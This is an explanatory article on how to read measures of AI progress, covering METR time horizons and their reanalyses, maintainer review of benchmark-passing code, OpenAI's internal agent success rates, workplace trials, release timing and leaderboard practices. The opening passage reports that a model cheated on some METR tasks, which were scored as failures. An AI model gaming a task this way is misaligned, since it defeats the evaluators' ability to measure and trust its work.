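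The largest value is at least 24 times the smallest, which is more than four doublings, or well over a year of progress at recent rates. The largest value is also far beyond the longest tasks in the suite, which took people about 30 hours, so it depends on extrapolating the curve to task lengths for which METR had no results. METR did not consider the figures robust.

Counting cheating as failure is best for measuring how often the model will do a task as instructed. But a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly, so 11.3 hours may understate its ability. Rescoring those attempts cannot show what it would have done if it had followed the rules, so METR would have to prevent the cheating and run the tasks again to find out.

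### METR's update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues at METR published results for public models on a new suite, TH2. METR estimates that some of its tasks would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and some are more open-ended. Faisal relayed The Information's figure of about a working week for the time horizon of recent models, including GPT-6 Astra. At the reported doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon grows about tenfold each year.

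This result bears out a prediction in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, which called it implausible that AI agents would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks ten months after Opus 4.6. Working from very precise specifications, agents had already built an imperfect web browser and C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. The post also predicted that METR might struggle to create similar software tasks long enough to measure the models' true horizons. TH2 has longer tasks, but many of their lengths are estimates.

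The table below combines Lee's figures for earlier models with the new one for Astra, taking a working week as 40 hours. The last column shows the doubling time that each pair of neighbouring rows would imply.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Implied doubling time since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
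| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.0 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about 40 hours | 4.0 months |

Opus 4.6's horizon is too uncertain to establish that progress sped up until February and then slowed down. If its true horizon were 5 hours, the bottom of METR's interval, the last two doubling times would be 8.1 and 2.3 months, and progress would seem to have slowed down and then sped up. Comparing GPT-5 directly with Astra gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months, close to METR's figure, although Astra's horizon comes from a different task suite.

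The estimated doubling time also depends on the starting date. In January, METR calculated 196 days for all models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. A horizon that doubles every 89 days grows about 17-fold a year, compared with less than fourfold at 196 days. The new figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is no evidence that growth has sped up since January. It isn't good evidence of a slowdown either, because METR has since corrected its method and replaced many of the tasks.

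#### Tasks that need judgment

METR also tested models on work that a program cannot easily grade. Models did worse than people at assessing philosophical arguments. Models also designed evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful, but Newsroom America reports that performance on this task has improved. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar".

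The two findings are hard to reconcile unless METR's bar was lower than what its staff would call useful. According to Faisal's summary, no model cleared the bar on work that needs judgment, which fits the first finding better than the second. Either way, ratings such as "clearly below" and "borderline above" only rank the models. They show that models got better at designing evaluations, but they can't be used to calculate a doubling time.

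These results also show why human time is an incomplete measure of difficulty. A skilled researcher might take a week to write a large program from a detailed specification and a week to design a useful evaluation. The two tasks count as equally hard when measured by time horizon, but Astra can complete many tasks of the first kind, while METR's staff have yet to see a model do the second well. Developers can automatically reward a model for code that passes its tests, but not for a good evaluation. Longer practice on checkable tasks may also improve a model's judgment, and the main open question about the chart is by how much.

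### Little change in difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes

Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested METR's assumption that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. They used the results of 26 AI models on the 228 tasks in version 1.1. Their first statistical model uses a spline (a flexible curve made of smooth pieces) instead of a straight line to relate difficulty to the logarithm of human time. All the AI models share the same spline, so it describes the tasks.

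Their second statistical model uses item response theory, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does. It estimates a separate difficulty for each task from the results of every AI model that tried it. The time a task takes humans predicts this difficulty, but two tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. The method also accounts for similarities between related tasks and gives less weight to repeated attempts by the same AI model, since these usually have the same result.

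Difficulty rises fairly steadily with the time a task takes humans over most of the range, but hardly at all between about 2 and 30 minutes. A small gain in ability can therefore move an AI model's horizon from one end of this region to the other. For example, if difficulty rose only as much across the whole region as it does in one doubling of human time elsewhere, the gain in ability that doubles a model's horizon elsewhere would raise it from 2 minutes to 30, which is almost four doublings on METR's chart.

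Nguyen and Fithian conclude that increasing task length from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Much of the gain from GPT-4's 4 minutes to o1's 40 was in the easier range.

To check that the new curves were not fitting noise, they divided the tasks into five groups and predicted the results on each group using statistical models fitted to the other four. Both of their statistical models made better predictions than METR's approach on all 12 measures they tried. Most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era, and for most individual AI models the difference could be due to chance. For the strongest AI models in the data, the old and new curves nearly coincide, so the flat region barely changes recent horizons.

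It does not undermine the overall trend either. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each AI model without converting it into hours. After rescaling, these scores accounted for 99.6% of the variation in METR's horizons (on a logarithmic scale). METR's chart therefore tracks ability on its tasks very well, even where the conversion to hours is poor.

Their warning about the future is more serious. The tasks they studied took people up to about 30 hours, and there is no reason to assume that difficulty rises at the same rate for longer tasks. If month-long tasks are hardly more difficult than week-long ones, a modest improvement in the models could raise horizons from a week to a month. If difficulty rises steeply, horizons could stall while models keep improving. Horizons on TH2 depend on such longer tasks, so METR would need to repeat this analysis on the new suite.

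### Errors in the human times

The other reanalysis looked at the human times themselves. METR treats each task's length as exactly known, even if it comes from two or three people or from an expert's guess. Transformer's article criticises METR for relying on a very small and biased sample of its own peers. A blogger, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to see how much such errors matter:

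- Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals of the horizons by 14%.
- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.
- Taking account of people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR averages only the successful times, which probably makes tasks look shorter than they are for a typical engineer.
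- In every variation, the doubling time moved by less than 10%.

The doubling time is so stable because it depends on ratios. If every task takes people twice as long as METR recorded, every model's horizon doubles, and the trend line moves up without getting steeper. An error of up to a factor of 2.3 in either direction would put Astra's horizon anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the same error shifts the date at which models reach a given horizon by only about four months.

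An error that affects long tasks more than short ones would change the slope, and ErnestScribbler identifies one such bias that METR's public data cannot rule out. METR may have given the harder tasks to better engineers, who would finish them faster than the people who did the easy tasks would have. The chart would then understate the horizons of recent models. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the measured horizon grew 180-fold in 35 months, a doubling time of 4.7 months. If the recorded times on the longest tasks were half what they should be, the true growth would be 360-fold and the doubling time 4.1 months.

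This is a blog post, and AI wrote nearly all of its code, so it deserves less confidence than a reviewed study. But the author published the code, so others can check it, and the main result is what one would expect from the arithmetic of ratios.

### Which readings survive

The trend on METR's own kind of task holds in both reanalyses. Models complete longer and longer software tasks with checkable answers, and for models released since about 2024 the length has doubled every three to four and a half months. METR's latest figure of 3.6 months is only about 10% below the familiar "four months". ErnestScribbler produced changes at least as large by varying the analysis, so the difference should not count as evidence of acceleration. METR's separate estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before is based mainly on a capability index, not on time horizons.

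The estimated task length is reliable only as a rough magnitude. The best models can reasonably be said to complete many well-specified software tasks that take a person days, but 40 hours is too exact. Small differences between models are even less reliable. Lee notes that the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice that for GPT-5.2, the previous leader, released two months earlier. But the interval for Opus 4.6 started at 5 hours, below GPT-5.2's estimate of about 6, so the chart alone could not establish that the newer model was better.

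The evidence does not support applying these time horizons to other kinds of work. When METR tried the method on video-understanding tasks, the time humans took was only weakly related to whether models succeeded. Nguyen and Fithian, who describe that study, also cite Mertens and colleagues, who found a similarly weak relation across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. In such fields a model may fail a five-minute task and complete a five-hour one, so a time horizon is a poor guide to what the model can do. METR's Matt Putz expects trends to remain difficult to establish for work that needs judgment.

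## Comparing test scores with results in real work

GPT-6 Astra has a time horizon of about a working week on METR's suite. Whether it would do as well on an employer's own work depends on the suite's external validity, the degree to which a test result holds in real conditions. A benchmark can have good construct validity but poor external validity. For example, it may measure skill at fixing well-described bugs very accurately but be a poor guide to results in a company where nobody describes the bugs well.

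### Why scorable tasks are a biased sample of work

Testers have to grade thousands of attempts, so they prefer tasks that a program can score. Such tasks need a goal fixed in advance and a result that shows up quickly. The instructions and files also have to contain everything the solver needs, because there are no colleagues to ask. "Make this function handle leap years" meets these conditions. "Find out why customers abandon the booking page, and fix it" fails all three, because someone has to decide what would count as fixing it, wait weeks for the evidence, and know which remedies the company has already tried.

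The effect on a score is easy to work out. Let w be the share of a job's tasks that a program could score, V the model's success rate on those tasks and U its success rate on the rest. Its success rate on the whole job is then:

w × V + (1 − w) × U

Suppose a program can grade 30% of the tasks in a job, and a benchmark includes only those tasks. A model that succeeds on 80% of them and 20% of the others succeeds on 38% of the job. If the two rates rise to 95% and 25% a year later, the benchmark score has risen by 15 points but success on the job has risen by only 8. Progress is likely to be uneven in this way because developers can train models most easily on tasks that a program can grade.

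Benchmark makers add another bias when they choose the difficulty of their tasks. In its January note on time horizons, METR says that it mostly creates tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within one or two years, so work that models are nowhere near doing tends to be left out. Time horizons also vary greatly with the type of task. In the same note, METR reports similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on looking at the screen, partly because the models saw poorly. METR estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in a real kitchen.

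Real work can also be more forgiving than a test. An employee can answer an agent's questions, point out a mistake and ask for another attempt, while most benchmarks allow none of this. Benchmark scores can therefore understate a model's usefulness as well as overstate it.

### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

Programming offers the clearest comparison, because programmers already have a routine for deciding whether work is acceptable. To change a shared project, a programmer submits a pull request, which is a proposed set of edits. One of the project's maintainers merges it into the code or asks for changes.

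METR (2026) asked four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 pull requests by AI agents that had passed the benchmark's tests, without telling them who had written each one. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human solutions, which the projects had merged years before. They accepted only 68% of these, which shows how much such decisions vary. To allow for this, METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model whose code the maintainers would merge 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 50%.

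Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed the tests. Adjusted merge rates averaged 24 points below the benchmark scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. The 68% is based on 47 solutions, so its 95% range is roughly 55% to 81%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty, but a gap would remain anywhere in that range.

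The maintainers rejected solutions for reasons ranging from poor style to breaking other code or failing to solve the problem. Many more of Claude Opus 4's solutions passed the tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but the maintainers would have merged hardly any more of them because the code was of poor quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved on Opus 4 mostly in code quality. Someone looking only at test scores would have overestimated the first improvement and underestimated the second.

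It is less clear whether the gap is growing. Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5, so the difference could be due to chance. When METR included only models that set records when they were released, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer usually revises a pull request after the first review. METR thinks better instructions could remove many of the faults, and it does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the share of rejected code may be quite different now.

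The gap was wider in an earlier study of larger changes. METR (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of the 15 solutions its staff reviewed was ready to merge. The human solutions to those tasks changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later study. Larger changes can contain more faults that tests don't cover, which may explain the wider gap, but the two studies also used different reviewers.

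#### FrontierCode 2.0

Cognition, a company that makes AI programming agents, has built FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark of 132 private tasks in real open-source projects. It grades solutions on whether a maintainer would merge them. Artificial Analysis explains that a solution scores zero if it fails any "blocking" check, however good the rest is. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reports that Cognition chose this approach because tests can't fully cover whether a change stays within its intended scope, matches the style of the surrounding code and avoids breaking something that used to work.

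Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score in October 2026, at 46%. GPT-6 Astra and two other models scored 42%, and with so few tasks the four-point lead could easily be chance. The stricter standard is not the only possible reason that 46% is so far below the 80.3% frontier models had reached on SWE-bench Pro. The tasks also differ, and many of the passes on SWE-bench Pro were on broken tasks. Cognition could isolate the effect of the standard by publishing how often the same solutions pass the ordinary tests.

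FrontierCode narrows one gap between tests and real work but leaves others. Someone else still chooses and describes the task, and the agent doesn't have to persuade anyone that the change is worth making.

### Success rates inside OpenAI

Companies can also measure how agents do on tasks that nobody designed as a test, as OpenAI does with its researchers' tasks. According to its November report, between March and October 2026 the agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. An agent counts as successful only if it finishes without human intervention.

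Success depended heavily on the type of work. Two of the following rates come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report published by the Russian technology site iXBT.

| Type of task | Success without human intervention |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
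| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

The tasks at the top mostly require an agent to read information and report on it, while those at the bottom require it to build or start something that must work inside a large private system. Broader categories show a similar pattern. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

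#### How OpenAI estimated success

OpenAI described its method in September, when it published the first of these reports. An AI classifier estimated from the agents' sessions whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out sessions with uncertain outcomes. Task lengths are also estimates, based on how long a person would need. The company updated the method for November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), so the two reports don't form a single series.

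Leaving out sessions with no clear outcome can make the measured success rate too high or too low. If these sessions are a share u of the total and the success rate among the others is p, the true rate lies between p × (1 − u) and p × (1 − u) + u. For example, if p is 46% and u is 20%, the true rate is between 37% and 57%.

The definition of success matters even more. In September, OpenAI reported that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one human intervention. If that was still true in October, the 35% of tasks that agents completed alone would be less than half of all successes, so the success rate including tasks done with some help would be above 70%. A manager who wants to leave agents running overnight needs the rate without help, while one whose staff can help the agents all day needs the rate that includes it.

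The rise since March may also partly reflect changes in what researchers delegate. For example, if agents always succeeded on 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks, a switch from delegating only coding to delegating 39% monitoring and 61% coding would raise the overall success rate from 25% to 46% without any improvement in the models. OpenAI's September data show that monitoring and technical help, the two types of task with the highest success rates, were among the uses that had grown most since January. But such a large shift within one band of task lengths is unlikely, and success also rose in the longer band, so the models probably did improve, though by less than the doubling suggests.

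OpenAI also measured itself, since it built the classifier, employs the researchers and sells the agents. Outsiders can't check the classifier's verdicts against the sessions. The 25% figure is unflattering, so the company is less likely to have chosen its figures for advertising, but the classifier could still be inaccurate. TechRadar also reports that researchers complained about work that looked finished but contained serious mistakes, which a classifier may miss too.

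Other companies' figures can't be used to check OpenAI's because they measure different things. For example, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Anthropic's figure is a share of the company's work, weighted by human working time, while OpenAI's is a success rate on tasks that researchers chose to delegate.

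### Naam's case against the charts

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues that figures like these contradict the well-known charts of AI progress. He starts from the length of task that agents complete with 80% success, which is about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools.

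For comparison, he converts models' scores on capability indexes into METR time horizons, counting about five points as one doubling. The resulting horizons are about nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long as the ones he calculates for those companies. He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real horizon is growing more slowly than the charts predict.

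The two sides of this comparison differ in their tasks, their definitions of success and the people whose time they use. METR gives every model the same suite of tasks, with full instructions. OpenAI's tasks are whatever researchers delegated that month, often with a vague request, in a huge private codebase. A 33-fold gap between such different tasks is not surprising, since METR found gaps of 40 to 100 times between software tasks and visual ones. The gap is evidence of poor external validity, but not of a mistake in METR's measurements.

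METR counts a success when the result passes an automated check. OpenAI uses a classifier to identify successes, and a single intervention rules out an autonomous success, whether the researcher stepped in to correct the agent or had changed their mind about what to ask for.

The human times may differ most. For METR's original suite, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed people with expertise in the relevant field, who would usually be slower than a researcher who already knew the code. Naam accepts that this could make up to a tenfold difference, but replies that his gaps are much larger. Even so, a tenfold reduction would shrink the gap for OpenAI from a factor of 33 to about 3, and METR's horizons grow by that much in roughly six months.

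The choice of an 80% success rate also affects his result. OpenAI's two published bands allow a rough check with METR's own formula for the curve. Taking the middle of the bands as 2.8 and 5.7 hours gives these horizons:

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 10 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes | 19 months |

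At an 80% success rate, the horizon of OpenAI's agents has hardly grown, as Naam claims. At 50%, it doubled about every five months, not far from METR's 3.6. The results differ because the October curve is flatter. Success on long tasks rose a lot, which lowers the estimate for short tasks relative to the middle of the curve. The 80% figures are extrapolated from only two bands, and Naam also had data on shorter tasks, so his estimate of the 80% horizon deserves more weight. But near-stagnation at 80% is weak evidence about the overall pace when the same agents show rapid growth at 50%.

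Some short tasks may also be impossible as written, which would limit the success rate any model could reach. If one in ten is impossible, an agent has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam's adjustment is meant to remove this effect, but it depends on how many impossible tasks there were.

The comparison at 50% is also more favorable to the levels shown on the charts. Astra's horizon of about 40 hours on METR's suite is about 18 times OpenAI's figure for October, and a tenfold difference in human times would account for most of that gap.

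Naam's practical conclusion still holds despite these objections. Someone who reads METR's chart and expects an agent to do a week of a researcher's work unaided will be badly disappointed, even at the company that built the agent. Naam also makes the stronger claim that the internal data refute METR's trend. To support that, he would need the internal data and METR's data to cover the same tasks, with the same standard of success and the same estimates of how long the tasks take people.

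### Trials and studies of people at work

The figures so far measure what agents do alone. Employers mostly care about what people achieve using agents, and to measure that, researchers must compare people's output with and without AI.

An early trial showed how far test scores and results in real work can diverge. In 2025, METR randomly assigned 246 tasks from 16 experienced open-source developers to be done with or without AI tools. The developers took 19% longer with AI. At the time, the best models passed the tests on 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, according to METR's later study of maintainers. One possible reason for the difference is that code can pass tests and still need rewriting. The trial is now out of date, because the agents of late 2026 are far more capable and developers have learned to use them differently.

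In a more recent study, He and colleagues found that 802 developers authored merged pull requests at 2.09 times the baseline rate. Merged requests are a better measure than lines of code or passing tests because they have been through some human review. But the increase doesn't show that the developers produced twice as much useful software, because developers can split the same work into smaller requests, and reviewers may become less strict when requests arrive faster.

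Demirer, Musolff and Yang tracked AI's effect from writing code to publishing it. They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

This result doesn't require AI to be bad at coding. Suppose writing code takes a share c of the work behind a release and AI makes that part s times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before. Releases then speed up by a factor of

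1 / (1 − c + c/s)

An increase of 180% makes s equal to 2.8. If coding was about 36% of the work, the formula gives 1.3, which matches the 30% rise in releases. The other 64% would include deciding what to build, reviewing the code and testing it with users. Models may do these tasks badly, or firms may not yet have tried to speed them up, and the release figures would be the same in either case.

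#### A trial in a biology laboratory

Software is unusual because models can act on it directly. Hong and colleagues tested whether AI helps people with physical work. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either language models or only the internet while attempting laboratory tasks that together model the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Models already did well on written biology benchmarks, so safety researchers had worried that a beginner with a model might be able to do such work.

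Only 5.2% of the novices with language models completed the set of core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. The group with models did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

The result is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists during the trial, but much weaker evidence that they gave no help. The two percentages correspond to about four and five people, so allowing for chance, the models could have lowered the completion rate to almost nothing or raised it to about 12.7%, nearly double the rate without them. More recent models may also give better advice, especially if they can interpret photographs of a failed experiment.

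### Slow adoption or limited ability

People who trust benchmarks can reasonably reply that these results are disappointing because work changes more slowly than models do. A new model can set a record on the day of its release, but a firm that wants to use it has to get permission, connect it to its systems, teach staff what to delegate, and hire or retrain people to check the output. By the time researchers have measured the effect, the developer has already replaced the model. On this view, workplace results show the same progress as benchmarks, but after a delay.

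*The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), by contrast, suggests that firms supervise agents closely because of real limits in the agents' ability. It cites a finding by Pan and colleagues that agents in commercial use typically take at most ten steps before a person intervenes. In the paper's own tests, even the best models failed about 40% of tasks, and the stronger ones failed mainly where they had to infer something the instructions left out. These models date from before January 2026, so current ones probably fail less often, but missing context remains a plausible reason for failure.

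OpenAI has few of the usual obstacles to adopting AI agents, because its researchers build them and have every reason to use them. According to company figures reported by The Rundown AI, by October more than two-thirds of the researchers had at least four agents running at once at the busiest point of an average day. Total running time had increased elevenfold, to the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. Reluctance to use AI can hardly explain why agents still failed three-quarters of the tasks that involved writing code for running models. The failures may still reflect how people delegate, since even keen users can write vague requests, but at OpenAI the more likely explanation is limits on what agents can do in a real setting.

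The evidence from ordinary firms is harder to interpret, because results would fall short of test scores under both explanations. But the two explanations imply different outcomes if researchers changed one thing at a time.

| Comparison | If ability is the main limit | If adoption is the main limit |
|---|---|---|
| A new model on the same tasks, with the same staff and procedures | Results improve at once | Results hardly change |
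| The same model after a year of practice and reorganisation | Results hardly change | Results improve |
| Firms that reorganised early and firms that did not, with the same model | Similar results | Better results in the early firms |
| Records of failed tasks | Wrong work despite full information | Missing access, unclear requests or finished work that nobody reviewed |

OpenAI could make the first comparison fairly easily by rerunning tasks from March on its October models, with the same starting files and instructions. That would also remove the effect of changes in what researchers delegate. The second comparison is harder, because companies rarely keep using an old model for a year once a better one is available.

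The fourth comparison depends on detailed records of what agents did. Open-world evaluations give an agent a long, realistic task outside a fixed benchmark. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* recommends that evaluators state in advance how much human help they allow, then release and analyse the agent's logs. Companies could apply the same rules to real work. Logs can show whether an agent failed because it misunderstood a program or because it spent hours waiting for a password.

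Trials can test both explanations together if they vary training as well as access to AI. Researchers could repeat the biology trial with current models and add a third group of novices who first practise using a model for laboratory work. If practice made a large difference, the original result would reflect users' inexperience more than the models' abilities. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% completion rate, the new trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as before.

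## Reading product releases and revenue

Many people judge AI progress by product launches and sales figures because these come out every few weeks, while workplace trials take months. Launches and sales depend on a company's commercial and safety decisions as well as on what its models can do.

### What a release date shows

A release shows that a company judged a model ready to sell on a certain date. The model had its abilities before then, because the developer tests and uses it first. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, reports that Astra showed significant advances in programming and cybersecurity in internal tests. Customers first got the model about four weeks later, as GPT-6 Astra. Part of the delay was deliberate. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company expanded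 its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

At the recent pace of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, four weeks of progress is only about one point. A constant delay moves every model's date by the same amount, so it doesn't change the measured rate of progress, but a growing delay makes progress look slower. If a company waits one month to release a model it finishes at the start of a year and four months to release one it finishes at the end, 12 months of progress is spread over 15 months of releases and looks 20% slower than it was. Growing delays are one reason METR's estimate for Anthropic rose when it included unreleased models.

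Some models are never released. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because it didn't meet the company's safety standards, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap*. OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. The cancellation doesn't show how capable GPT-6.1 Astra was, but someone who followed only releases would have seen no new OpenAI flagship for more than two months and might have concluded that progress had stalled.

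A company can also sell a model while withholding some of its abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) places Astra at the "Critical" level of the company's cybersecurity scale. With the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step. Fortune (2026) reported that the small group of testers with full access to these capabilities included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure.

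According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models*, Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2 with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and Anthropic offers it only to organisations it has approved. If an outsider gives Fable, the public version, a hacking test and it refuses, the low score reflects the safeguards. A release therefore shows that a company had the abilities it sells by that date, but the company may also have had others. Calling a model dangerously capable is also good advertising, so such claims need outside confirmation.

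### Version names and release counts

Between them, OpenAI's list of releases and TecAdmin give these dates for October and November 2026:

| Date | Release | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October | GPT-6 for ChatGPT users worldwide | Wider access to a model family launched in September |
| 26 October | GPT-6.1 Terra | A fast model for operating computers |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | One new model with two levels of safeguards |
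| 10–18 November | Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon | Three Google models at different prices |
| 16 November | Qwen4-Max | A new model from Alibaba |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | A new flagship and a cheaper model |

Four companies released eight models in the ten days from 9 November, but the count is a poor measure of progress. Two of the eight are the same model, and several others are cheaper products for everyday work. Fable 5.2 raised the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index by five points, about four months of progress at the recent pace. More launches that month would not have raised it further unless one of the models beat Fable. Companies also release models to match a competitor or fill a gap in their price list. Terra, for example, costs half as much as two other OpenAI models and is meant for high-volume tasks such as processing invoices, according to PYMNTS's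 *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

Version numbers are no better as a unit of progress. GPT-5 came 29 months after GPT-4 and scores 24 points higher on the same index, while GPT-6 Astra came 13 months after GPT-5 and scores 19 points higher. Two-thirds of the first gain had already come with o1, which had no GPT number. Google now names its models after chemical elements. Neon is heavier than carbon, but Gemini 4 Neon costs less than the full price of Gemini 4 Carbon. Mowshowitz says the naming system makes no sense.

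### How launch tables mislead

A company can choose which benchmarks to publish after it has seen its results. Suppose two equally capable models are tested on 20 benchmarks and each scores higher on ten by chance. Either company could then publish only the ten its model won. A table that includes a loss is a little more credible. Anthropic's table for Fable 5.2, for example, shows it scoring 51.4% on AutomationBench, behind Gemini 4 Carbon at 53.9%.

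The choice of comparison model matters as much. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored nine points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench-Science. GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's previous flagship, so the gain measures the company's own progress, not its lead over competitors. Comparison tables also go out of date quickly. Google released Gemini 4 Neon the day after OpenAI's announcement, so the announcement could not have included it.

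OpenAI claimed a lead of 5.5 points over Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, at 5% of the cost. Fable's score leaves out nine tasks, which make up 7.4% of the test. If Fable scored 50% on the other tasks, full marks on those nine would raise its score by 3.7 points and cut OpenAI's lead to 1.8 points, while zero on all nine would widen the lead to 9.2 points.

Both models have the same list price per token, so the claimed 20-fold difference in cost must come mainly from how much text each model used. GPT-6.2 Astra may well be much cheaper, but Fable ran at its maximum effort setting, and a customer who chose a lower setting would probably see a smaller difference.

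### Testing many variants and publishing the best

A company can improve its score without changing any test conditions by entering several versions of a model and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines this practice on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A statistical model uses the votes to rate each AI model, allowing for the strength of its opponents.

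The study covered 2 million of these contests and 243 models from 42 providers, from January 2024 to April 2025. It found that the site let a few large companies test many private variants and withhold the scores they didn't want. Meta tested 27 variants in one month before releasing Llama 4. The large companies also received far more data from the site. Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models together got 29.7%.

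Access to that data can be valuable. In one experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, and the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. ArenaHard uses the same kind of requests as the Arena, so the gain doesn't show that the model got better at anything else. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They disclosed this, but their interest is a reason to read the operators' reply closely.

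LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that every provider may test several variants, and that the bias from picking the best one "vanishes rapidly" as new votes come in. A rough calculation supports the second point. On a rating scale like the one used in chess, 2,000 votes leave a standard error of about 8 points, so if 27 variants are equally good, the luckiest will score about 16 points too high. After another 18,000 votes, the early ones make up only a tenth of the total, and the overestimate shrinks to less than 2 points. But LMArena used to announce a score once a model had collected 2,000 votes since testing began, so the bias was largest when the launch was in the news.

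New votes will correct a rating that was high by luck, but if voters really prefer one variant, its higher rating will last, whether or not it is better at mathematics or programming. According to The Decoder, the operators consider helping models "optimize for millions of people's preferences" to be "a positive thing". That is a fair defence of the ranking as a measure of which answers people prefer in a short exchange, but not as a measure of general capability.

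When Meta launched Llama 4, the model in the ranking was not the one it had released. The ranking's operators wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the ranked version to appeal to human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

The rules have since become stricter. By September 2025 the site kept a public log of changes to its method (LMArena, 2025). The site is now called Arena, and its April 2026 policy requires a company that wants a score before release to make the model public within two weeks and confirm in writing that the public model is the one tested (Arena, 2026). Otherwise Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can test the public version. These rules should prevent another case like Llama 4, but a company can still test several variants and release the one voters like best. Singh and colleagues had asked for a limit on variants,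 such as three at a time, and a ban on withdrawing scores.

### What revenue adds

Sales are evidence that people with their own tasks and budgets find a product worth paying for, which benchmarks can't measure. The best public figures come from Anthropic's October 2026 IPO prospectus. Its revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025, and reached $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*.

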